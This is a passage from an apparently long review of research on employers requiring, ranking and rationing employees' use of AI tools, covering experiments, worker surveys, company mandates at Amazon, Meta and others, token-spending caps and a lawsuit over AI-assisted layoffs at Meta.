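Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that online workers produced more when they knew an AI rather than a person would assess their work, but the quality was lower for a given amount of work. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. Automated assessment may therefore encourage the kind of AI use that people hide from a human evaluator.

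### Required use compared with free choice

The best direct test of compulsion is an online experiment by Maisch, Bipp and Walczok (2026), reported in *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*. German employees from a range of industries did two short personnel tasks. They chose four extra duties for a new job from a list of 11, then wrote an advertisement for the job. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without any aids, to use ChatGPT, or to decide for themselves whether to use it. The final sample was 505 people.

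| Average score | No AI allowed | AI required | AI optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose methods (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.48 | 3.79 |
| Freedom to make decisions (1–5) | 3.45 | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Amount of information to process (1–5) | 2.67 | 2.28 | 2.47 |
| Feeling of having too much to do (1–5) | 2.36 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| Enriching duties chosen (0–4) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 2.68 |

People required to use ChatGPT felt less free to make decisions than people who could choose whether to use it, by nearly a full standard deviation. The gap was wider among people who had said beforehand that they cared a lot about autonomy at work. Those required to use ChatGPT also chose fewer duties that would make the new job more rewarding, which was the experiment's measure of performance. People barred from using AI also felt less free to choose their methods than those with a choice.

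Participants who could choose whether to use ChatGPT may have used it less than those who were required to. If so, part of the gap between the groups reflects the effect of using AI rather than the effect of being required to use it. Judging by the workload scores, though, many who had a choice probably did use it, because optional use reduced the feeling of having too much to do almost as much as required use did. A better test would compare people who used the tool equally, some by choice and some because they had to.

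Maisch and colleagues also removed 17 people who ignored the instruction to use ChatGPT, and 30 who used AI when they weren't supposed to. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The 17 might have resented the order most, in which case the real effect on autonomy is larger. But people who ignore an order may also feel free, which would make the effect smaller. The performance result could also be specific to the tool, a very small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and requiring people to use a more capable model might affect performance differently.

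There is a respectable case for requiring employees to use AI, at least for a while. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes an experiment at a company where the staff who matched teachers with students made little use of an algorithm designed for the task. They used it only for the customers least likely to sign up, so its results looked poor, which confirmed their low opinion of it. Requiring staff to use it on ordinary cases could break that cycle.

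CUHK Business School, in Hong Kong, similarly describes research that favours a short period of structured use where scepticism is high, though one of the researchers warns that companies must handle it carefully. This supports a trial period rather than a permanent quota. MedTech's records offer a little support for the idea. Under the lower target of 110 queries, a quarter of active users exceeded the target by more than 10 percent, compared with 5 percent under the higher target of 220. Some of them may have found the assistant worth using, but the lower target was also much easier to exceed.

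There is less evidence on motivation. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports average ratings of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, of 4.93 for creative work that people did alone and 4.08 for work they did with AI. Fortune (2025) reports on four experiments with 3,500 participants, in which people who used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it felt 11 percent less intrinsic motivation and 20 percent more boredom. Both sources compare using AI with not using it. There still seems to be no good experimental evidence on whether requiring people to use AI lowers their motivation further, or whether letting them choose their tools would prevent the drop.

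### Setting a target for output instead

An employer can also demand more output and let staff decide how to use AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that colleagues have approved. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

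The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the announcement came out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI had raised a typical developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

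Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so some of this could reflect how keen or busy they were. Two methods that use stricter comparisons between developers give average gains of roughly 14 and 18 percent, but neither is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

He and colleagues found much less evidence of gaming than there was at MedTech. Working code that a colleague has to approve is harder to fake than a question to a chatbot. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

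But approval came to involve less human review. Pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but this crude measure of quality would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

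This fits Holmström's argument that measuring results lets an employer be less strict about methods, and his warning that people neglect whatever the measure leaves out. The developers kept much of the control over how they used AI. Their reviewers, who had no target for careful reading, had more work and less say in what went into the product. The case can't show that an output target is better than a usage quota, because the two companies differ in almost everything else and every developer at the software company faced the same target.

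### Pay, ownership and the long run

All of these studies vary or observe control over AI use, but none varies who owns the tools. MedTech and the software company supplied the tools their staff used, and the researchers supplied them in the experiments with freelancers and German employees. No experiment appears to have given some workers a company account and others a private account or a self-owned tool, then compared how they work, though one would be fairly easy to run.

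Pay and bargaining power are harder to study this way. In a short experiment, a worker's wage and her chances of finding another job stay the same whatever she does. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers are harmed later, when a company that has learned from their records negotiates the next period's pay. An experiment would have to last through at least one pay round to detect this, and it would also need to track who receives the gains. Salespeople at MedTech sold more under the lower target, but higher sales could mean bigger bonuses for them, bigger profits for the company, or both.

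MedTech's logs include one case of collective influence, though Gong and colleagues did not set out to study it. Headquarters lowered the target within three months because staff complained through their branches. In 15 branches this made no difference for the rest of the year, because local managers kept enforcing the old target and did not have to adopt the new one.

The studies are also short compared with the changes that worry people most. Almog's task took about half an hour, and Maisch and colleagues' two tasks fitted into one sitting. Gong and colleagues have ten months of data. He and colleagues have 28 months, but less than a year of that comes after the mandate. Noble's machinists took years to learn a machine's quirks, and an employer might take as long to discover that nobody could do the job without the software. To detect that kind of deskilling, researchers would need to test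 people without the AI repeatedly over several years, including some who had never had to use it, and each new mandate makes such people harder to find.

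## Surveys of who supplies AI tools and who must use them

Published estimates of how many employers require staff to use AI differ widely. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) reports that 6 percent of US workers have an employer that requires it, based on responses from 2,078 workers in April 2026. *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Now Require Employees To Use AI* (2025), a press release from the résumé website AIResumeBuilder.com, reports that 58 percent of US companies require it, based on responses from 1,295 business leaders published in September 2025.

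The better estimate of how many workers face a mandate is 6 percent, partly because a second survey of workers supports it. In August 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC found that 6 percent of workers were at a company that required AI and 5 percent at one that banned it. Another 34 percent said AI was optional, and 55 percent said their employer had no official policy.

### Why leaders and workers give such different answers

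Part of the gap comes from counting companies that require AI only in some jobs. HRTech Edge's *Survey Finds Most Companies Now Require Employees to Use AI* splits the 58 percent into 24 percent of companies that require AI in every role and 34 percent that require it only in certain roles. For example, among 100 companies with 100 staff each, 24 might require everyone to use AI, and 34 might each require it only of their 10 programmers. Then 58 companies would have a mandate, but the mandates would cover only 2,740 of the 10,000 workers, or about 27 percent.

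That is still far from 6 percent, and company size seems unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. A survey of leaders can count a ten-person start-up the same as a national retailer, so size could explain it if the companies with mandates were much smaller than the others. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) shows that people in larger workplaces use AI more. It puts AI use in the US at 53 percent in workplaces with more than 250 employees and 26 percent in those with fewer than ten.

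Leaders may also overestimate how much their staff have to use AI, because they use it so much themselves. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* found that 51 percent of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26 percent of staff who managed nobody. A chief executive who tells staff that everyone should use AI may mean this as a requirement, while the staff hear a suggestion. The wording of the survey question probably matters a lot too. In a 2026 survey of 918 employed adults by the website Omni Calculator, 22 percent said they had official AI tools that they were "expected" to use.

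Neither of the two original samples is random. HRTech Edge doesn't report how AIResumeBuilder.com found the leaders it surveyed or how big their companies were. Founder Reports recruited through Prolific, the same paid-survey website that Cullen and colleagues used, and 38 percent of its respondents used AI for work every day, about three times the rate Gallup found that February. People who use AI that much are presumably more likely than average to work under a mandate, so 6 percent may even be too high for the whole workforce.

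Both publishers also had something to gain from a striking number. A company that sells AI help with job applications benefits if job seekers believe employers insist on AI skills. Founder Reports earns money from affiliate advertising and asks anyone who cites data from its *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026) to link back to the site, so it has a reason to want attention but no obvious reason to prefer a low figure to a high one.

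AIResumeBuilder.com's figures on penalties have the same weaknesses. Among companies that required AI use, 65 percent offered training to reluctant staff, 35 percent blocked their promotion and 10 percent fired people who refused. If these figures are accurate, about 6 percent of all the companies surveyed would fire someone for refusing to use AI. The written policies of named companies are better evidence of what penalties exist.

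### How many people use AI at work at all

The polling company Gallup has the best regular US figures on this, because it recruits its panel by random sampling and surveys more than 20,000 employees at a time. Kemp reports the February 2026 results in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and the May results in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. The August results are in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

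| Share of US employees, 2026 | February | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Use it at least a few times a week | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Use it daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Say their employer has integrated AI | 41% | 47% | 49% |

Daily use in August was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, but between 8 and 17 percent in the other seven industries. If mandates follow the same pattern, they could cover almost no one in shops and restaurants and many workers in software, even though the national average is 6 percent. SurveyMonkey's figures also imply that mandates cover at most about one in ten of the people who use AI at work, since 37 percent of its respondents never use it at work.

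Other good surveys give somewhat different totals, mostly because they count different things. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55 percent of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Bick and colleagues asked simply whether people used generative AI for their job, and 43 percent of US workers said yes. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) counts only chatbot use and gives 38 percent.

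None of these figures separates people who have to use AI from people who choose to, and there still seems to be no official statistic on mandates. WFH Research's *August 2026 SWAA Questionnaire* (2026), for a survey of up to 8,000 Americans, comes close to covering them. It includes a question about how many days a week the employer requires people to work on site, and an option for people who don't use AI to say that their employer doesn't want them to. It has no option for people who use AI to say that their employer requires it, a gap that one extra question would fill.

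Bick and colleagues came closest to measuring who supplies AI tools and who must use them. They asked workers in the US and six European countries whether their employer encouraged AI use, supplied a tool or offered training. Encouragement and a supplied tool both strongly predicted whether someone used AI, but training did not. Differences in encouragement, jobs and workers together accounted statistically for nearly all of the gap in AI use between the US and Europe, which was about 11 percentage points. This doesn't prove that encouragement causes use, because workers who are keen on AI may ask for a tool or be more likely to remember being encouraged.

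Employers were much less likely to encourage chatbot use two years ago. In October 2024, 12 percent of employees said their employer encouraged it, 8 percent said their employer discouraged it, and half said their employer did neither, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025).

Asking employees whether they are encouraged to use AI also can't show whether they are being helped or pressured. Gallup reports that in organisations that have adopted AI, 78 percent of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are frequent users, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Some of those managers may be answering questions and finding time for people to learn, and others may just keep bringing AI up.

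### Voluntary use at Yale

In late 2024, Yale University released Clarity, an AI platform that gives staff access to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini through a Yale interface. The university says using it is voluntary. UNITE HERE Local 34, the union for Yale's 3,933 clerical and technical workers, argues in *Artificial University*, published in October 2026, that in practice many of them face steady pressure from managers.

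The union combined a survey of its members with individual accounts and its own membership figures. The survey, conducted in March 2025, drew 2,455 responses from roughly six in ten members, and 719 respondents (29 percent) said their department used AI or automation. This shows how far the technology had spread by then, but not how many people felt pressured to use it, and much of what members describe happened later that year. The evidence of pressure therefore comes from the individual accounts.

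Dana Greene, a senior administrative assistant in the School of Public Health, had to attend a team meeting for AI training in October 2025. At about every other fortnightly meeting after that, her manager encouraged staff to use AI. When Greene had a question about travel policy, the manager told her to ask Clarity first. An anonymous worker in the fundraising office said AI use was "a mandatory and non-negotiable part of my job" by April 2025. That office now advertises for people who can work with the university's AI platforms.

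Greene could reasonably tell a pollster that AI was optional, while her colleague would say it was compulsory. A Yale administrator would presumably say it was optional for both of them. Survey results from the same workplace can therefore be quite different depending on who responds, even if everyone answers honestly.

Some of the pressure to use AI came from workload rather than from instructions. Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, describes a union rally in October where one member said she was doing the work of three people because Yale had not filled vacancies, and needed the AI tool Clarity to cope. Fear of falling behind can also push people to use AI. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 65 percent of respondents feared falling behind if they didn't use AI to adapt quickly, but Microsoft sells AI and surveyed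 only people who already used it at work.

Tamera Sternberger's case differs because her managers' use of AI changed her job. She used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors, which she says was at least half her work. Her managers now produce nearly all of that text with AI, and she organises events, which includes moving equipment and setting up rooms. Asking her whether she has to use AI would not reveal this loss of control.

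Local 34 published this study of its own members during contract talks and chose which accounts to include, so it should be read with caution. The accounts show that this kind of pressure exists at Yale, but not how common it is. The union also says Yale broke an agreement to give 90 days' notice of new technology, and has filed a grievance that may go to arbitration.

The membership figures are the weakest part of the union's argument that Yale uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave. Membership fell about 4 percent, from 4,112 in April 2025 to 3,933, but Yale froze hiring in June 2025 and offered staff an incentive to retire in April 2026. Either could explain a fall of that size without AI.

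### Workers who bring their own AI

Yale supplies the tool, but many people elsewhere use a private account for work. There seems to be no reliable current count of them. Gallup's figures give a minimum for a similar group, employees who use AI at work but don't report that their employer has adopted it. In August 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work and 49 percent said that their employer had integrated it, so at least 4 percent were in this group. The same subtraction gives 9 percent for February. The real numbers must be higher, because many people at companies with AI don't use it. Gallup concluded from its 2025 results that some employees were probably using personal tools or didn't know what their employer had, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

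A much higher figure still circulates from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, which found that 78 percent of knowledge workers who used AI brought their own AI tools to work. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) mistakenly applies this figure to all 31,000 knowledge workers surveyed. The figure is also out of date because far more employers have adopted AI since 2024.

The best evidence on who pays for AI tools comes from a survey of 2,021 US adults in March 2026, described in Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026). Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 76 percent of those with a subscription from their employer used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 percent of those who paid for their own subscription and 38 percent of those on a free plan. Many people therefore pay for a tool they use largely for their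 employer's benefit. Others pay nothing and probably get a weaker tool. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether employers' subscriptions lead people to use AI more or whether heavy users persuade their employers to buy them.

Employers often don't know that their workers use AI. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,012 US workers by the careers site Resume Now. In the survey, 25 percent had used AI openly with their team and 15 percent had used it without telling their manager, so more than a third of those who used AI had kept it from their manager. Hiding AI use isn't quite the same as using a private account, because a worker can hide what she does on a company account or be open about using her own.

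Banning AI doesn't reliably stop people from using it either. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose employers did not allow generative AI. Five admitted to using it anyway, and some participants did so on their own laptops. They were reluctant to lose the speed it gave them, and one described having to choose between hiding it and being slower. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the study shows that an employer's rule can push someone onto a private account she would not otherwise need.

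### Who gets a say in choosing the tool

There is even less evidence on whether workers help choose the AI they use. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes employers that leave staff to find their own tools, steer them towards a licensed product, or build tools for internal use. Only the first approach clearly leaves the choice with the worker, and none of the large surveys measures how common each approach is.

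The limited research available suggests that most people have little say in the AI tools they use at work. The American Association of University Professors holds that faculty should have primary responsibility for policy on online education. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), based on a survey of members, reports that many institutions depart from such principles and that most faculty members have little input. A report from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (2026) says that administrative and entry-level workers are less likely to have input into how employers introduce AI, though it affects them more directly than most. It adds that they still influence how AI is used through union negotiations and their own working habits. According to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management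 and surveillance* (2026), two-fifths of union members report contract provisions on automated management and surveillance tools, but these provisions don't necessarily give workers a role in choosing AI tools.

Some workers with no formal say over AI tools ignore instructions to use them. In Omni Calculator's survey, 26 percent admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work. The true figure may be higher, since people who hide this from their manager may also hide it in a survey.

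Workers' own reports are a reasonably good measure of where AI use is common. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' answers in a 2024 European survey with the share of businesses using AI, across 303 combinations of country and industry, and found a correlation of 0.86. But workers can't report AI they don't notice, such as a system that ranks their job applications or schedules their shifts in the background.

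Surveys are also a poor measure of what a mandate to use AI achieves. An employee at MedTech who sent the assistant the same question 200 times could truthfully tell Gallup that she used AI at work every week. In May, one in five US employees told Gallup they weren't sure whether their employer had integrated AI, so many of them are unlikely to know who owns the account, who can read their prompts or what happens to the records when they leave.

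## Company cases of usage targets, rankings and spending caps

Partnership on AI interviewed call-centre agents in India, who felt more in control when managers treated the software's prompts as suggestions rather than orders. The software also assessed calls and predicted how the customer would rate the service. Some employers used these assessments only for coaching, so agents could take the advice that made sense and ignore the rest. Others fed them directly into performance reviews, which often didn't account for the context of a difficult call.

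Partnership on AI attributes the difference between these companies to how each runs its business. A company that gives workers little training and expects them to leave soon will see more value in software that checks whether they are following instructions. Ownership of the software does not explain the difference, since the agents did not own it at any of these companies.

An employer can also use its authority to protect workers. A data-labelling company in sub-Saharan Africa asked some staff to test new software while they worked, and exempted them from the strict targets their colleagues had. This gave them time to suggest improvements, and they could still earn bonuses for speed and accuracy.

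### What five companies required

By early 2026, several large companies had made AI use part of promotions or performance reviews. The newsletter article *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026) gives the fullest list and takes its account of Accenture from the Financial Times. Two other articles repeat parts of the list: heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, on Amazon, and a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026; roughly, "When tokens become performance, employees are driven onto a new racecourse").

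| Company | Rule | Measure | Consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Associate directors and senior managers should use the firm's key AI tools | Weekly logins | "Visible input" to summer promotion decisions | Internal email in the Financial Times, via Jordamøn |
| KPMG | Reviews in 2026 grade AI use | Not reported | Affects the review | Jordamøn |
| Meta | Reviews in 2026 cover "AI-driven impact" | Not reported | Affects the review | Jordamøn; Huxiu |
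| Amazon | 80 percent of developers should use AI every week | Share of developers who do | None reported for individuals | Financial Times, via heise online; also Jordamøn |
| Block, a payments company | Everyone must use generative AI daily | Not reported | Part of performance evaluations | Jordamøn |

Accenture's measure is the easiest to satisfy without doing anything useful, because a senior manager can log in and then close the window. Managers may struggle to apply Meta's measure, though it sounds much better. As Huxiu's columnist points out, a feature might ship early because of AI or because the requirements turned out to be simple. Companies count tokens, the units of text in which vendors meter AI use, largely because nobody then has to judge whether AI made the difference.

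Amazon's rule differs from the rest because it is a target for the whole company. Amazon would still meet it if one developer in five never used AI, but no developer knows whether her manager will let her be one of them. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

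These cases show what large employers can do, but not how many do it. Journalists have more reason to write about Amazon than about an insurer with no AI mandate, so a long list of mandates is compatible with the survey estimate that 6 percent of US workers face one. Many of the articles also repeat the same few newspaper reports, and details change in the retelling. For example, Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) dates Amazon's 80 percent target to May, but Jordamøn had already described it in February.

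A leaked rule doesn't show that the company enforced it. Jordamøn doesn't mention anyone whom Accenture refused to promote for logging in too rarely. At Block, an employee told leaders that morale was the worst in four years, but the company was also cutting about a tenth of its staff, which would lower morale even without an AI rule.

### Why employers push

Employers have some good reasons for wanting more AI use. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, and at MedTech fewer than 15 percent of staff had used the company's assistant before it set a quota. *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*, by the management consultancy Korn Ferry, says the most reluctant employees are often those who have spent a career learning one skill, such as software developers. Some of them are probably just attached to their habits, but others may know from experience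 when the tool gets things wrong, and a count of logins can't distinguish between the two groups.

Companies also want evidence that their spending on AI was worthwhile. Korn Ferry cites a Stanford University figure of $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024, and its head of AI strategy, Bryan Ackermann, describes "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense". In a PwC survey that Jordamøn cites, 56 percent of companies said they had got nothing out of AI. Executives can reasonably suspect that staff aren't using the tools enough to benefit, but higher usage doesn't prove that the investment was sound, particularly if staff know that executives want to see it. Jordamøn also cites a ManpowerGroup survey of nearly 14,000 workers in which more than half had received no recent training, so a company with low usage might do better to start with training.

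A third reason is consistent quality. Warehouse workers in the United States told Partnership on AI that they liked systems that stopped them from putting an item in the wrong place or using the wrong label, and some took more pride in their work as a result. This supports compulsory use where the tool is reliable. The data labellers in Africa liked the speed of their less reliable tool, but when it outlined an object wrongly, they had to wait for it to finish and then find its mistakes. Many would rather have done those images by hand, and a company that cares about quality should let them.

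Security is a good reason to control which AI tools people use. If staff paste customer records into private accounts, the company can't enforce its own contract terms on how those records are handled. This justifies requiring anyone who uses AI for work to use the company's account, but it doesn't justify requiring everyone to use AI, because an employee who writes her own emails leaks nothing to an AI vendor.

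### Rankings that staff built themselves

The most notorious measures of AI use were internal rankings, and employees seem to have built the two best-known ones. At Meta, an employee made a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. According to Fortune, their total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Huxiu adds that top users received titles such as "Token Legend" and that the highest-ranked user consumed about 281 billion tokens. At the list price Huxiu's columnist uses, $5 per million tokens, that one person's use would cost about $1.4 million for the month, though what Meta actually paid is not public. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, made the top 250. Bosworth had told a conference about an engineer who spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and produced five to ten times as much,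 and had said there should be no upper limit.

Amazon's KiroRank scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI development platform. Some raised their rank by running AI agents on tasks that nobody needed, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". An agent left running overnight calls the model repeatedly, so it produces a much higher score and a much bigger bill than a person typing questions can.

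Amazon switched KiroRank off in late May 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the leaderboard's creators had "good intentions" and asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) reports Amazon's position that a group of employees built the tracker informally and that the company itself counts tokens only to measure costs. According to the official announcement that 404 Media describes, however, the ranking was shut down because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI.

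Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that Amazon dropped the ranking because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. One admitted to cheating after managers said that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Even a ranking that colleagues built for fun becomes part of a mandate once managers start asking about usage, whether or not a written rule mentions it.

Amazon still measures AI use, but according to heise online it has moved to a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is harder to fake than a token count. But a developer who ships excellent code without AI would presumably still score badly, so the score, as described, still depends on her method as well as her results.

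In October Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the guidance tells them to embrace AI but also to recognise when AI doesn't help. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), token use and adoption remain useful signals under the guidance, though making them targets may add cost or complexity. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, emphasises that Amazon kept the numbers. The guidance formally gives engineers back some say over when to use AI, but whether they have it in practice depends on whether their managers stop asking about the numbers.

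### When the bills arrived

Jordamøn warned in February of a loop in which weak returns lead executives to demand more AI use, resentful staff use it carelessly, and the returns stay weak. Within a few months, several companies had started to limit AI use instead. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and that Meta was reining in staff spending on tools from Anthropic and other companies. Uber and Walmart also introduced caps.

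The reason was cost. The price of a token had fallen sharply, but agents use so many more tokens that companies' AI bills tripled. According to Constantin, the most enthusiastic firms spend $7,500 per employee per month, or $90,000 a year, which is as much as many of those employees earn.

Pricing by the token also changes an employer's incentives. If a company pays a flat $30 a month for each person's subscription, a pointless query wastes a minute of someone's time but adds nothing to the bill, so pushing people to use the tool more looks harmless. If the vendor charges by the token, every pointless task costs money, and setting a usage target amounts to telling employees to spend more.

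Microsoft provides the most detailed figures on individual spending, although they come from its employees rather than from the company. Staff there keep a spreadsheet in which they voluntarily share their pay, and in 2026 it gained a column for monthly AI use. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*, relaying a report by Gadget Review, gives the results:

| Microsoft division | Median monthly AI spending | Highest reported |
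|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | not given |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | not given |
| Azure | $241 | not given |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 |

The overall median was about $300. Only around 350 of Microsoft's more than 223,000 employees gave a figure, and people who track their token use carefully are probably not typical users. One person in the division with the lowest median reported the $28,000, spent over 28 days, and TechRadar acknowledges that the figure may be a mistake. The table is decent evidence that a few people use far more than their colleagues, but not of what Microsoft spends per employee.

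The article reports that Microsoft was watching heavy users more closely, and quotes a memo from Jay Parikh, the executive in charge of CoreAI: "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for." Despite its headline, it doesn't report a cap at the company. AT&T's restriction on access is a much firmer limit.

These employers first required staff to use AI and then cut back on it. A wish to show a return on spending explains both decisions rather better than a wish to control people. A company that mainly wanted to monitor its staff would have had little reason to cut back on a tool that records so much of what they do. But as far as these reports show, staff had no more say in the cutbacks than in the requirements. Whoever holds the account for a metered tool can order people to use it and ration it a few months later, without any change in ownership.

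Employers have a reason to ration AI use that they didn't have with an artisan's chisel, which cost almost nothing to use for one more cut. An engineer who has rebuilt her way of working around AI agents, perhaps because her reviews depended on it, can lose much of the benefit when the finance department sets a monthly limit. This is the hold-up problem from the economic models, with the worker's time as the investment. At Meta, pressure to use AI and pressure to spend less on it may have overlapped, since reviews in 2026 were supposed to reward AI-driven impact while the company was trimming its AI budget. How Meta's managers handled this is not clear from the reporting, and no one seems to have measured whether the caps at any of these companies reduced useful work.

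### The lawsuit over usage scores at Meta

On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California over the job cuts it had announced that spring. They say Meta used AI systems to help choose which 8,000 people to lay off, and that the scores counted against anyone who had been on medical or family leave. The complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), lists "AI-token-usage dashboards" among the inputs, along with keystroke data and algorithmic performance rankings. The lawsuit appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI to choose whom to lay off, according to Carrier Management (2026).

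Suppose an employee uses 10 million tokens a month and takes three months' leave during a six-month review period. Her monthly average is 10 million if the dashboard leaves out the months she was away, but 5 million if it counts them as zeros. The second method ranks her level with a colleague who worked throughout and used half as much AI. One plaintiff says this happened to her AI-adoption score, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. US law forbids employers to hold protected leave against someone, and a measure that looks neutral can also be unlawful if it falls more heavily on one group and the job doesn't require it. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for family. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the scoring therefore hurt women more than men.

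Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Even if people did make them, that doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a manager who looks at a dashboard before deciding can pass on its errors.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs while the case continued. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits, but that money could later make up for most of what they stood to lose. Because four people on Meta-sponsored visas might have to leave the country within 60 days, he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected them.

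The employees had also asked for a longer-lasting order, which the judge had yet to rule on. Meta replied that they could get everything they wanted from the individual arbitrations they had already started, according to *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (MLex, 2026). On 24 August the judge said they were unlikely to get the order. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably win, and that he thought arbitration suited their claims better. In arbitration, they can ask for an independent audit of how Meta chose whom to lay off. No outlet appears to have reported a later ruling, so the allegation about usage scores remains unproven, and no court has rejected it after a full hearing.

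Every large layoff includes some people who have recently been on leave, so the 26 plaintiffs' own histories can't show whether taking leave made Meta staff more likely to lose their jobs. Testing that would mean comparing all Meta staff who took leave with colleagues who didn't, in similar jobs and with similar earlier ratings. If those who took leave lost their jobs noticeably more often, the next step would be to check whether token counts explain the gap. Meta has the records for this, but the plaintiffs don't. A Reuters analysis on Euronext's site quotes the judge as saying "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Arbitration is also private, as the analysis points out, so other employees may never find out what the records show.

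### Reports of Chinese staff paying for their own AI

Employers that rank AI usage pay for the tools themselves, but some Chinese technology companies reportedly leave the cost to their staff. Huxiu's columnist heard this from a friend at a large technology company. The friend's employer had given everyone who kept their jobs after a round of layoffs a free token allowance, and recorded who used the most. The friend had also heard of several other companies that paid for nothing, where employees who wanted to keep up bought their own subscriptions. The expensive ones cost 2,000 yuan a month, which the column equates to a month's rent in Shanghai, and the cheap ones cost 200 or 300 yuan.

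This is weak evidence. The column names none of the companies, and its account is second-hand. A summary at the top of the page presents the friend's story as the fact that some big Chinese companies give staff no free tokens, which is more than the column supports. The practice may well exist, but the column doesn't show that it is common or that any company has made it a formal rule. MedTech, the Chinese company with the quota of 200 queries, supplied its assistant itself.

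The columnist makes a good point about why such a practice could survive. An employer that told its programmers to buy their own computers would look ridiculous, because people see a computer as company equipment. An AI subscription is billed monthly, like a gym membership or a video service, so it can pass for a personal expense even when the job can't be done without it.

An employee with a private AI account comes closer to owning the tool than she would with anything Amazon or Meta offers. She keeps her login when she leaves, and her employer may never see her prompts. But if her manager expects AI-assisted output and would rate her lower for falling behind, she has no more choice about using AI than someone with a company account and a quota, and she has to pay for the account herself.

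## Court rulings and legal rights over AI tools

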